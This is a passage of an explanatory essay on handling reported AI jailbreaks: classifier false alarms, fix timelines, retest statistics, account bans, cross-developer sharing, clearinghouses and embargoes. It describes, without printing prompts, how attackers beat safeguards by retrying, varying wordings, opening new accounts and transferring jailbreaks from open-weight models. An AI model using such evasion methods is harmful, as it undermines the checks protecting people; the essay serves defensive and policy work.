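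The average also doesn't show who gets the false alarms. Suppose security staff send 10,000 of the million requests and all 5,000 false alarms fall on them. Half of their requests would be blocked or sent to a weaker model, while other customers would notice nothing. Katie Moussouris made a similar complaint in July in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She argued that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most of the organisations in need of help will never qualify for Mythos. She gave no figures for how much work the new classifier disrupts, and Anthropic hasn't published a false-alarm rate for it. Outsiders can measure one. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tried this with harmless exam questions, but warns that its results are a snapshot because Anthropic can adjust the classifier at any time.

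A second check can reduce false alarms. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, uses two stages, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A probe reads the model's activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to another model, which judges the request and the answer. In the hypothetical service, a second stage that cleared nine in ten false alarms would leave about 500. It might also clear some of the ten harmful requests by mistake.

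The developer can also define more precisely what the safeguard blocks, though that takes time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how, over several weeks, Anthropic's staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and tested it. In the company's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Anthropic says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

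The order of events matters for disclosure because a developer that has to act within days will tend to block too much at first and correct it later, leaving its customers with false alarms in the meantime. Accepting those false alarms is reasonable when the finding concerns a pathogen, but much harder to defend when it gives attackers nothing new.

### Can jailbreaks be fixed at all?

Google has made the broadest case that jailbreaks can't all be fixed. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, its bug bounty staff wrote that a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks and that fully mitigating them "may be completely infeasible". They added that it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters to a programme that pays only the first person to report a bug. Google again excluded jailbreaks when it launched a new AI bounty in October 2025, according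 to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

Moussouris objects for a different reason. She wrote on Luta Security's website in June that the behaviour in Amazon's report "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would only weaken the model for defenders.

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave reject Google's claim that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work. They write in AI Frontiers that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

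Much of this disagreement arises because people use "fix" for repairs of very different sizes. A developer can block a single reported technique. Anthropic took under three weeks to block the one Amazon reported, and by its own measurement the fix works over 99 percent of the time. Moussouris was wrong if she meant that nobody could stop the technique, but her main point was that blocking it burdens defenders, which Anthropic has conceded.

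Blocking a whole class of techniques is harder, and the best evidence that it can work is the benchmark by Peng and colleagues. It partly supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave, but even a 1.3 percent success rate can be a problem because attackers can retry. If every attempt had an independent 1.3 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.987¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.73). Real attempts aren't independent, and each failure gives the developer a chance to notice the attacker, so a retrained classifier is much more useful when combined with account monitoring.

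Whether a class is worth blocking also depends on how much harmless work it includes. Very few people have a good reason to ask for help making a nerve agent. Biology is less clear-cut because, as Anthropic points out, making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against. In cybersecurity, the same request may come from an attacker or from a consultant the target has hired. Moussouris's argument is strong here, because the developer would have to find out who the user is, and no amount of classifier training can do that.

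Nobody has fixed the underlying weakness. ARI, an AI policy group, explains that a model learns statistical boundaries between what it should and shouldn't do, and attackers look for inputs that fall on the wrong side. Anthropic says that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI said that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. He saw progress but credited it more to effort and investment than to smarter models, so waiting for the next model may not solve the problem.

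Google is therefore right that the list of jailbreaks will never be complete. This is a good reason to keep working on the model, but not to leave reported jailbreaks unfixed. Software vendors don't expect to find every bug either, but they still patch the ones people report. Google is also concerned about duplicate reports, which make it harder to decide whom to pay, but it could accept reports without paying for them.

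### How long fixes take

Developers have rarely published how long they took to fix a reported flaw, and most of the public examples from 2025 and 2026 concern flaws that resemble ordinary software bugs. In July 2025 CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. Combined with an attack that hijacked the agent, they could let an outsider control the user's session. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. Aurascape, a security company, reported a flaw in the same product on 4 August 2025. Aurascape says OpenAI confirmed it that day and patched it within two weeks.

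The closest example for a jailbreak is Fable 5. Anthropic announced the new classifier 21 days after it released the model, so the fix took at most 21 days. The case is atypical because the model was offline for most of that time, the government was waiting for an answer, and Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to hurry.

OpenAI mentions roughly weekly meetings and a "rapid feedback loop" for the UK AISI tests in 2025 but gives no timing for any of the reports. VentureBeat reports that in an earlier round of testing, 16 of 110 attempted attacks on ChatGPT Agent exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. It says engineers deployed fixes before the launch but gives no individual dates.

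In all the dated examples, the fix came well within the 45 days that CERT/CC allows for software. That suggests a fixed deadline could work for a single jailbreak, but the sample is small and probably skewed toward fast fixes, because companies have little reason to publicise slow ones. It also leaves out reports that got no real answer, such as Barton-Cooper's to xAI.

A deadline would also need to specify what the developer must finish by then. The developer could block a pattern in a day and retrain a classifier in a few weeks, but a retrained model could be ready only with the next release. If a jailbreak exploits what Anthropic's draft severity scale calls "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch", the developer might have to restrict access by the deadline and keep working on the repair afterward.

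Training accounts for only part of the delay. Peng and colleagues note that a quick response also depends on clear procedures and on being able to test and deploy an update quickly. Someone has to read the report first, and Anthropic says it is setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long fixes take for each model, so that outsiders could compare developers. A company could easily game this figure if blocking the exact prompt in the report counted as a fix.

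## Checking that a fix works

After the clinic's vendor patches its booking system, the researcher can test the fix by changing the digit in the web address again. Whether or not she sees a stranger's appointment, she will almost certainly get the same result tomorrow. The chemist can't check her developer's fix so easily, because a model that refuses her old prompt once may still answer it on another try.

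A model's output is usually partly random, so it may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. A classifier that blocks the reported prompt may miss the same request with two sentences swapped. The developer may also change the model or the classifier a week later. A retest therefore estimates how often a method still works for the wordings tried and the version running that day.

### The retest, step by step

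The tester should first reproduce the finding on the old safeguards. If she can't, the method's failure against the new ones doesn't show that the fix works, because she may be using the method wrongly. The developer has to keep the old version available, and the tester has to know the original set-up. Longpre and colleagues note, for instance, that Claude has different modes, such as extended thinking. A method may work in only one of them.

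She then runs the reported prompt many times against the new safeguards, counts how often it gets through, and changes it as an attacker would. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might do this. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) When a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer makes several edited versions and gives each to a different tester, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky case.

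The classifier's trainers should not have seen these variants. Otherwise, the test mainly shows that the classifier fits its training examples. In the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, retraining worked less well against altered attacks than against familiar ones, so a developer that retested only the familiar ones would have overestimated the fix. The tester should also try the same method on other subjects, because a classifier trained to block the chemist's questions about nerve agents may still allow questions about pathogens that use the same method.

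Experts then have to judge how much the answers that still get through would help. Clymer and colleagues would score each one from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards, so that a vague paragraph scores lower than a complete set of instructions.

The tester also has to measure new false alarms, because a classifier that refused every question about chemistry would pass all the tests so far. She can send the same harmless requests to the old and new safeguards and compare the refusals. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* made a similar comparison with its exam questions, using Claude Opus 4.8 as a control. For Amazon's finding, routine coding and debugging requests would make a better test than exam questions, because Anthropic expects the extra false alarms there.

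Finally, she has to repeat the test after every update. Software engineers call this regression testing, and they run it automatically because a later change can bring back an old fault. Outsiders may not know when a developer has retuned a classifier. Anthropic says its classifiers may change in response to feedback, and it plans to refine the new Fable 5 classifier to block fewer harmless requests. Loosening a classifier could let an old method work again.

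After Anthropic narrowed what Fable 5's biology safeguards block, for example, any biology jailbreak that the earlier, stricter classifier had stopped needed another test. Missing one that now works could be serious, because Anthropic says the model could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else.

A fix can also become outdated even if the developer changes nothing. UK AISI says developers may need to retest when people discover new ways around safeguards. Clymer and colleagues go further and recommend continuous testing, with testers free to search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets. In their simulation, which uses illustrative numbers, the risk exceeded the developer's limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a response within a month would have been in time. They warn that a month would be too slow if the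 jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

### What a 99 percent block rate means

If a fix blocks 99 percent of attempts, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | about 10% |
| 69 | about 50% |
| 100 | about 63% |
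| 300 | about 95% |

A fix that blocks 99 percent of attempts gives much less protection than it sounds if nobody stops the attacker from trying again, because he will succeed once every 100 attempts on average. It protects more when he needs a lot of help. A project that needs ten separate answers would take about 1,000 attempts, but one good answer might be enough for a nerve agent.

The tester can use the same formula to work out which pass rates her results rule out. If she makes 300 attempts and none gets through, the true pass rate could still be 1 percent, but she would see this result only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). She can therefore rule out a pass rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence, but not one slightly lower. When no attempts get through, the upper limit on the pass rate at this confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.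 She would need about 3,000 attempts, all unsuccessful, to rule out a pass rate above one in a thousand.

The number of trials also matters when a few attempts succeed. If 3 of 400 attempts get through, the fix has blocked 99.25 percent, but the true pass rate could be as high as about 1.9 percent at the same confidence level. If 30 of 4,000 get through, the block rate is the same, but the upper limit falls to about 1 percent.

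In June, officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but no number of trials can show that an attack will never succeed. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* argued that what matters is how severe a breach is and how quickly countermeasures take effect. The attack success rate that a retest allows should depend on both. One successful attack in a hundred may be tolerable if it reveals a minor software flaw and the developer notices quickly, but not if it reveals how to make a pathogen spread.

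### When attempts aren't independent

The formula can overstate or understate an attacker's chances. Suppose one wording in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks one at random has a 1 percent chance of success, no matter how many times he repeats it. But if he picks the one that works, he can use it every time and share it with other people.

Attackers can also learn from refusals. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of success on the first attempt, and that chance rises by one percentage point with each further attempt. The chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is then about 43 percent, compared with about 10 percent if the attacker learned nothing.

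Testers can overstate their evidence by counting repeated attempts as independent trials. If 300 trials consist of 30 wordings tried ten times each, and each wording either always works or always fails, the tester has only 30 independent trials. If none of the wordings gets past the fix, the test rules out only success rates above about 10 percent for such wordings. A published block rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of distinct wordings.

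Monitoring and bans limit how often an attacker can try. If the developer closes an account after five blocked attempts, an attacker with a 1 percent chance of success each time has about a 5 percent chance per account. He would need about 14 accounts to have an even chance, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open another account.

Clymer and colleagues would separately measure how long it takes to replace a banned account. In their main test, the developer tells a tester when it would have banned her and adds time to her score, but lets her continue, because constant bans would leave testers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. A second team works out how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts allow for methods that would be illegal to try. If each replacement took two days, the attacker would need nearly four weeks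 to get his 13 extra accounts.

But strict bans need a classifier that rarely flags innocent people. The new Fable 5 classifier flags more routine coding than the old one did, so closing accounts after five flags could ban many ordinary programmers.

### The evidence for "over 99 percent"

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99 percent of cases. That figure doesn't cover other techniques, and Anthropic hasn't said whether the cases included altered versions of this one.

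Anthropic also hasn't published how many attempts it made, how many wordings it used, or who chose them. If the attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them without being stopped could have up to a 63 percent chance of getting something through. Anthropic says the model may then give information that "isn't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker". That claim depends heavily on how well somebody judged the few answers that got through, and Anthropic hasn't said who judged them or how many they read. If it made 400 attempts, for instance, at most three answers would have got through.

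The figure is plausible, because a classifier trained to recognise one known technique should do well against it, and the benchmark by Peng and colleagues produced similar numbers. The classifier is more likely to fail on altered versions of the technique, and Anthropic has published nothing about those.

The only outside support for the fix is Anthropic's report that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Testing both was right because it allows a direct comparison. But the praise also covers the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had already got past, so it doesn't show how much the fix improved them. The praise may refer to Fable 5's defences as a whole. Anthropic doesn't say whether CAISI tried Amazon's technique, or how many times.

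CAISI does not appear to have published its own account of the test, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported, citing Anthropic, that CAISI had tested the new safeguards and "described them as" extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had said only that CAISI agreed with this description, which Anthropic had also applied to the old safeguards.

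Other government statements are about the decision to lift the controls and give no test results. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* reports that, in a letter to Anthropic that Reuters saw, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The government can therefore act if the fix later fails, but the public can't tell what would count as failure.

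CAISI may have good reasons to keep some of its results private, since they could show attackers where to look. But it publishes some of its work on attacks, including *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. CAISI could presumably say how many times its staff tried Amazon's technique without explaining how the technique works.

More details are public about UK AISI's test of the launch version, and they are more informative than the phrase "extraordinarily strong". According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, after about two days UK AISI's testers could get the model to take several harmful steps with software tools, but not to complete a long attack. UK AISI cautioned that these were interim results from a shortened testing window and that the time its testers needed did not measure the safeguards' relative robustness.

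### Who should check

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step process that developers can use for a fix as well as for a new model.

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards, including how the developer will keep them effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, using third parties to collect it or to assess what the developer has collected.
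4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

UK AISI suggests sharing the explanation with outsiders for criticism and publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

Anthropic has done the first step well for cyberattacks. Under its July list, the classifiers should block all requests to debug malware but allow requests to reverse-engineer it, which defenders do to understand an attack. Testers can use the list to tell a failed safeguard from permitted behaviour. For the Amazon fix, the third step is the weakest, because Anthropic has published little of the evidence.

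UK AISI's advice doesn't specify which third party to use. The developer has the best access, since it can run thousands of attempts against the old and new versions and see which layer blocked each one. But it wants the fix to pass. In June, for example, Anthropic couldn't sell Fable 5 until the government was satisfied. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying contractors a bonus for getting past the safeguards, replacing those who do much worse than their peers, and barring them from owning shares in the developer. These measures would make the testers try harder, but the company would still choose which results to publish.

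The person who reported the flaw knows the method best and has good reason to check whether it still works. But she usually has only an ordinary account, so she can't run the old safeguards for comparison, and the developer may ban her for trying the method again. She also may not know which model she is testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that before Anthropic suspended Fable 5, even professional testers couldn't easily tell whether they were getting the full model or a lesser one. Anthropic now says it notifies users when it blocks a request and sends it to Opus 4.8, which should make blocked attempts easier to count.

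Amazon was better placed than most reporters to check the fix. Anthropic says the two companies reviewed the report and the evidence together, but it doesn't say that Amazon retested the fix. Even a retest by Amazon would not have been fully independent, because Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, so it also had reasons to want the model back.

A government institute can get much deeper access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company gave both institutes several early versions of its classifiers and kept providing newer ones. Their testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after deployment, which suggests that they were trying to break the safeguards. Anthropic has also promised to share the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks so that government partners can test them independently.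 These institutes don't profit when a model returns to the market, but CAISI's superiors had a stake in the result because CAISI belongs to the department that had suspended Fable 5 and was deciding whether to restore it.

An independent auditor would avoid that conflict, but could have another if the developer chose and paid it. It would also need the developer's help. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on internal testing systems, large computing budgets or configurations that the public can't use. Simula found similar practices across the industry. An auditor checking a fix would face the same obstacles, although those benchmarks measure what a model can do rather than how well its safeguards work.

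For a serious finding, the reporter would ideally help write variants of the original prompt, and a government institute or an auditor would run them on the model before and after the fix. The developer should agree on a pass mark with them beforehand, which would also settle when a partial repair is good enough to end an embargo. The developer could then publish the date and version of the test, the number of wordings and attempts, how many got through, who judged the answers, and the change in false alarms, since none of this would tell an attacker what to type.

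## Telling other developers and the public

The developer has now fixed the chemist's jailbreak, and a retest suggests that the fix mostly works. But she found the jailbreak on only one company's chatbot, and a competitor's chatbot may still explain how to make a nerve agent when given the same text. Unless somebody warns the competitor, an attacker blocked by the first chatbot could switch to the second.

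### How far jailbreaks transfer

A jailbreak transfers if it also works on models its finder never tried. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, write that an attack on one system "will likely succeed on another". They estimate that a responsible finder might want to warn a dozen organisations, and that filling in the forms could take a day or more.

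Because jailbreaks can transfer between models, attackers can also search for them in private. Someone who looks for a jailbreak using a model on their own computer sets off no moderation flags and has no account to lose. The description of CyberScoop's podcast interview *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* mentions jailbreaks from small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". This shows that such transfer can happen, but not how often.

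A jailbreak that works on one model may well fail on another, though. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and jailbroke only Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One likely reason is that companies put different classifiers around their models, and these may block a method that fools the model itself. A jailbreak that works on Fable 5 is presumably more likely to work on Grok than the reverse, so warnings about the best-defended models are probably the most urgent.

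Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that a flaw in one model could appear in dozens of products built on the same technology. If a tutoring app sends its users' questions to the chemist's chatbot on the developer's servers, a new classifier there can protect the app too. But if the app runs on its maker's own copy of an open-weight model, somebody has to tell the maker separately.

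The chemist usually can't work out who else is affected, because few companies have given her permission to test their models. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the university's Software Engineering Institute, says that people who report a problem in one system don't check whether other vendors' systems share it.

### Sharing between developers

In its undated statement *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic called for a "responsible disclosure process" in which developers would tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. It was piloting one with other, unnamed AI companies and said best practices were not yet clear.

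The Frontier Model Forum now runs a more formal arrangement. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It started by briefing researchers at other companies on work that members had published, including several jailbreaks from Anthropic, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information:

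- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards
- threats to models, such as who is trying to gain access to them and how
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.

The agreement also limits recipients to using the information for safety and security, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. A company may use a competitor's jailbreak to improve its own safeguards, generate training data that closes a known gap, test its models or look for the same weakness in its own systems. It may not use the jailbreak to advertise its own product as safer. This ban removes one good reason for a developer to stay silent, but the nine uses do not include warning customers or the public.

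The full text of the agreement isn't public. A forum commenter complained in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that this made it impossible to check whether or how the Forum would enforce it. The published summaries mention no deadline for passing on a jailbreak and no duty to fix one. Since the agreement is voluntary, a member may be free to keep an embarrassing finding to itself.

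The evidence that members use the agreement comes from the Forum. In February 2026 it reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had shared security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and safety protocols. It had also used shared information to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May it claimed that sharing had led to concrete improvements across its member firms. It did not say how many jailbreaks had been shared or how much time passed between discovery and warning, and it gave no example of one company fixing a flaw because another had reported it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing in AI Frontiers, want the Forum's members to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it.

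The Forum's account doesn't necessarily contradict Longpre and colleagues, who found little evidence of such sharing. They consulted their experts in the summer of 2025, when the agreement was a few months old, and confidential sharing would leave few public traces. A yearly count of shared jailbreaks would settle the question without revealing any of them.

Legal uncertainty may also limit sharing. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that companies needed clear guidance on what they could share under export controls and antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He also asked when the public might obtain sensitive information that companies had given the government. Eight days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5.

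The agreement's most obvious gap is that neither SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, nor any Chinese developer belongs to the Forum. The Forum has said it intends to pilot sharing with other frontier AI companies.

But a warning helps only if the recipient acts on it. Google had been party to the agreement for 16 months when FAR.AI published its results for Gemini. FAR.AI had built its attacks from publicly documented techniques, so Google didn't need a confidential channel to learn about them. Developers need fixes for attacks like these more than they need information about them. FAR.AI therefore published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with its leaderboard, consisting only of defences that at least one developer already uses. A shared standard like this could do more about well-known jailbreaks than another warning. The Forum's channel is more useful for new jailbreaks, which other companies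 can't read about elsewhere.

### What FLARE-AI can deliver

The Forum's agreement is for companies, but anyone who finds a flaw can report it through FLARE-AI, a tool that Longpre and colleagues released as a demo in July 2026.

The chemist would first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Her first two answers determine which further questions she sees. She must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30. The tool then produces a report in JSON-LD, a format that other organisations' software can read and sort. If she names a particular model, the tool suggests sending the report to its developer and to relevant coordinators and incident databases. She can change the list before sending the report, or download the report and send it herself.

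Longpre and colleagues describe a choice of dozens of recipients. Zhu and colleagues explain that the demo creates the report and the list of recipients, but so far delivers only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive reports. The chemist would have to contact the rest herself, though she wouldn't have to write a new report for each one.

One of the connections leads to VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform for coordinating software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC's staff and the AI security response team at the same institute would review a report and, if they considered it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. McIlvenny says they can also issue CVE identifiers and public notes. This would give the chemist an experienced coordinator, but her jailbreak may not meet the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, and software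 specialists would need outside help to judge an answer about nerve agents. Carnegie Mellon University says the connection to VINCE is already built but gives no example of a jailbreak that has gone through it.

Sending one report to many recipients can also waste their time. The Frontier Model Forum warns against burdening organisations with information that arrives without context or clear relevance. FLARE-AI structures reports and suggests recipients, but it doesn't test whether a reported jailbreak works on each recipient's models, so a dozen companies could each spend days checking a method that affects only two of them.

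More recipients also make a leak more likely. Suppose each has a 2 percent chance of leaking the report before a fix, independently of the others. With three recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 6 percent, but with 12 it is:

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22

That risk may be acceptable for a jailbreak that produces insults. For the chemist's jailbreak, she should remove from the list any organisation that can't fix the problem or help coordinate a fix. She should check especially for public incident databases, because they exist to publish what they receive and FLARE-AI may select some of them automatically.

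### The clearinghouse proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse, an independent body that would receive reports, grade them and pass them to every affected party. They see FLARE-AI as a first step towards one.

The clearinghouse would accept reports all year from users and outside researchers, after verifying their identities. The checks would make it harder for criminals to use the clearinghouse to learn how defenders respond, but they would also rule out anonymous reports. Someone who broke a developer's rules to find a jailbreak might prefer to post it under a pseudonym instead of reporting it.

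It would also grade the reports against a common standard, to which all the leading developers would contribute. Outside specialists would check answers that appeared to meet the standard. The Forum's new framework for cyber jailbreaks could provide part of it, but chemistry and biology would need their own.

Once it had confirmed a jailbreak, the clearinghouse would notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo. It would also help developers share defences, for example by securely hosting data for training classifiers. It would first have to run the jailbreak on developers' models to find out which were affected, but the proposal doesn't explain how it would get permission. Without special access, its testers would break the usage policies under which independent researchers already risk being banned, and they might see a different version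 of the model from the one an attacker uses.

Finally, when the embargo ended, the clearinghouse would help finders publish their work under their own names and pay them a bounty from money the developers provided. It would also publish figures on how often jailbreaks occurred, how serious they were and how long each model's developer took to fix them. Of everything in the proposal, developers have the least reason to produce these figures themselves. But a developer that disliked its figures could stop contributing, so contributions should be fixed several years in advance, or the funding should come from elsewhere.

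A clearinghouse would also be an obvious target for attackers. It might hold working jailbreaks for every major model, sorted by severity, along with the harmful answers and the names of people who know how to produce more. The classifier training data could be just as useful to a thief, since a good classifier needs many variants of each attack. FLARE-AI avoids the problem by not storing reports, but a clearinghouse would need to keep the prompts to grade jailbreaks, check fixes and repeat the tests after later updates.

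It could still limit what a thief would get by deleting harmful answers once experts had graded them, storing prompts separately from the names of the affected models, and keeping the most dangerous prompts on computers with no internet connection. Some concentration already exists, since the Forum's members say they have shared repositories of jailbreaks. CERT/CC already takes a similar risk by holding reports of unpatched software flaws. But a stolen software flaw usually loses much of its value once customers install the patch, whereas an old jailbreak may still work on another company's model or on an open-weight copy.

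Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new ones. As the Forum's director he has an obvious interest in this view, but he is probably right about speed, because the Forum already has legal agreements and a working relationship with six developers. However, it currently has no way for an outside researcher to submit a jailbreak and follow it to publication, and it answers to the companies whose performance the figures would measure. As a practical compromise, CERT/CC could receive and track reports, the Forum could pass them quickly to its members, and specialists independent of both could grade the chemical and biological ones.

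### How long the embargo should last

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the older norm in software as an embargo of a few months. For AI jailbreaks, they propose a limited embargo that allows "reasonable time to fix", but they don't give a number of days.

A software embargo has to give the developer time to write a patch, and may also give customers time to install it. The developer of a hosted model doesn't need the installation time because it can protect all its users at once. Judging by the few fixes with known dates, CERT/CC's 45-day embargo would be generous for blocking a single technique on one hosted model, but not for retraining the model.

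Disclosure is harder when several developers share a flaw. Suppose the chemist's method works on three companies' models. One company fixes the flaw in five days, another takes 30, and the third never replies. If the embargo lasts until everyone has a fix, the third company can block publication indefinitely. If it ends when the first company is ready, the chemist's article may show attackers how to use the other two models. Coordinators have long dealt with this problem in software, and Longpre and colleagues point to Vultron, a formal model for disclosure among several parties, though no such model can force a company to fix its product.

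A single end date makes this worse than necessary, because different facts become safe to publish at different times. On day 45 the chemist could announce that she had found a universal jailbreak, that two companies had fixed it and that a third hadn't answered, while still withholding the method. This would put public pressure on the third company and give attackers little they could use. She should be careful about naming that company if its model is easy to attack, since the name would show attackers where to look. A coordinator could instead tell the company's large customers privately and name it publicly later.

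As in software, the embargo should be shorter if attackers are already using the method. If somebody has posted the jailbreak online, the embargo has failed. Yet of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues audited, only the forms from CERT/CC and Google's bug bounty ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or plans to do so soon. Other developers could easily add this question.

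An embargo has no natural end for an open-weight model, because the developer can't repair downloaded copies. The delay may still give the developer time to fix the next version and companies that host the model time to add classifiers. After that, keeping the method secret is the only protection for the remaining copies, and it weakens as more people find similar methods.

### When openness helps defenders

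Software researchers defend publication partly because it helps more people protect themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers not to assume that the same reasoning applied to their work. They argued that the effect of publishing depends on whether attackers would have discovered the information anyway, how well attackers and defenders can each use it, and whether defenders can find a fix and distribute it widely.

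Software often does well on these tests. Many flaws can be found by more than one person, and a vendor can write a patch that removes the flaw from every computer that installs it. AI research may do worse because the weakness an attacker exploits isn't always in a computer. For instance, if a new technique makes fake videos more convincing, no patch can make people harder to fool.

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing before ChatGPT existed, about the publication of AI research, so their conclusion may not apply to jailbreaks. Asking their questions about jailbreaks gives mixed answers.

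The harder a jailbreak was to find, the less likely attackers are to find it on their own. Publishing a simple variation on a well-known technique gives them little, but publishing a method that took specialists months to develop may give them something they couldn't have developed themselves. Published jailbreaks are also much easier to use than most software flaws, because attackers who read a description of a flaw may still have to write an exploit, while those who have a complete jailbreak only need to copy the text.

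A company can easily roll out a fix for a model it hosts, but the fix is likely to be partial, and no one outside the company can install or improve it. Publication therefore can't prompt customers to install a patch, which is its main benefit for software. It can help only indirectly, by giving other developers and researchers something to study or by embarrassing a company that ignores reports.

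Embarrassment seems to push software vendors to fix flaws. Longpre and colleagues cite research by Arora and others, which found that disclosure greatly accelerated patch releases. If the same is true of jailbreaks, the possibility of publication protects people even when the finder never publishes. Permanent secrecy removes that pressure and can also provoke the kind of publication developers fear most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X rather than give up the right to discuss them. They also mention a researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, as a reminder of what can happen when vendors make legal threats or break good-faith commitments.

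So Shevlane and Dafoe's warning applies to a full jailbreak that still works. It applies much less to other facts about the case, which do little to help an attacker.

| What someone might publish | Who gains | What an attacker learns | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a jailbreak existed | Customers, researchers and legislators | That the safeguards failed at least once, which he probably expected | After the fix or at the end of the embargo |
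| Its severity | People deciding whether to use, insure or regulate the model | Which model may be worth attacking | After the fix or at the end of the embargo |
| The time to fix | Customers comparing developers | How long his own jailbreak might last | After the fix, or as "not fixed" at the end of the embargo |
| Its general class | Other developers and researchers who build defences | Where to start looking for variants | After all known affected developers have had time to respond |
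| The full method | People who build or test safeguards | A working attack, or a good start on one | To vetted people first, and publicly only if variants no longer work or the harm is minor |
| The harmful outputs | The few experts who check the grade | The dangerous information itself | Never, for CBRN weapons |

The general class is the hardest item to judge. Saying that a jailbreak exploits long conversations, for example, could help dozens of research groups design better classifiers, but it would also narrow the search for attackers. If the class is already well known, publishing it adds almost no risk. If it is new, the chemist should give other developers time to test for it before publishing.

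Even a report that a jailbreak existed is less useful if no trusted party can confirm it. With ordinary software, a sceptic can install the old version and reproduce the flaw. Longpre and colleagues note that users of online services often can't see which version they are using and may be unable to reproduce a problem after it is fixed. Once the developer has changed its classifier, the chemist can't prove her claim without revealing her method, and the developer can dismiss the claim as exaggerated. If a clearinghouse had reproduced the jailbreak during the embargo, it could confirm her account without publishing her prompt.

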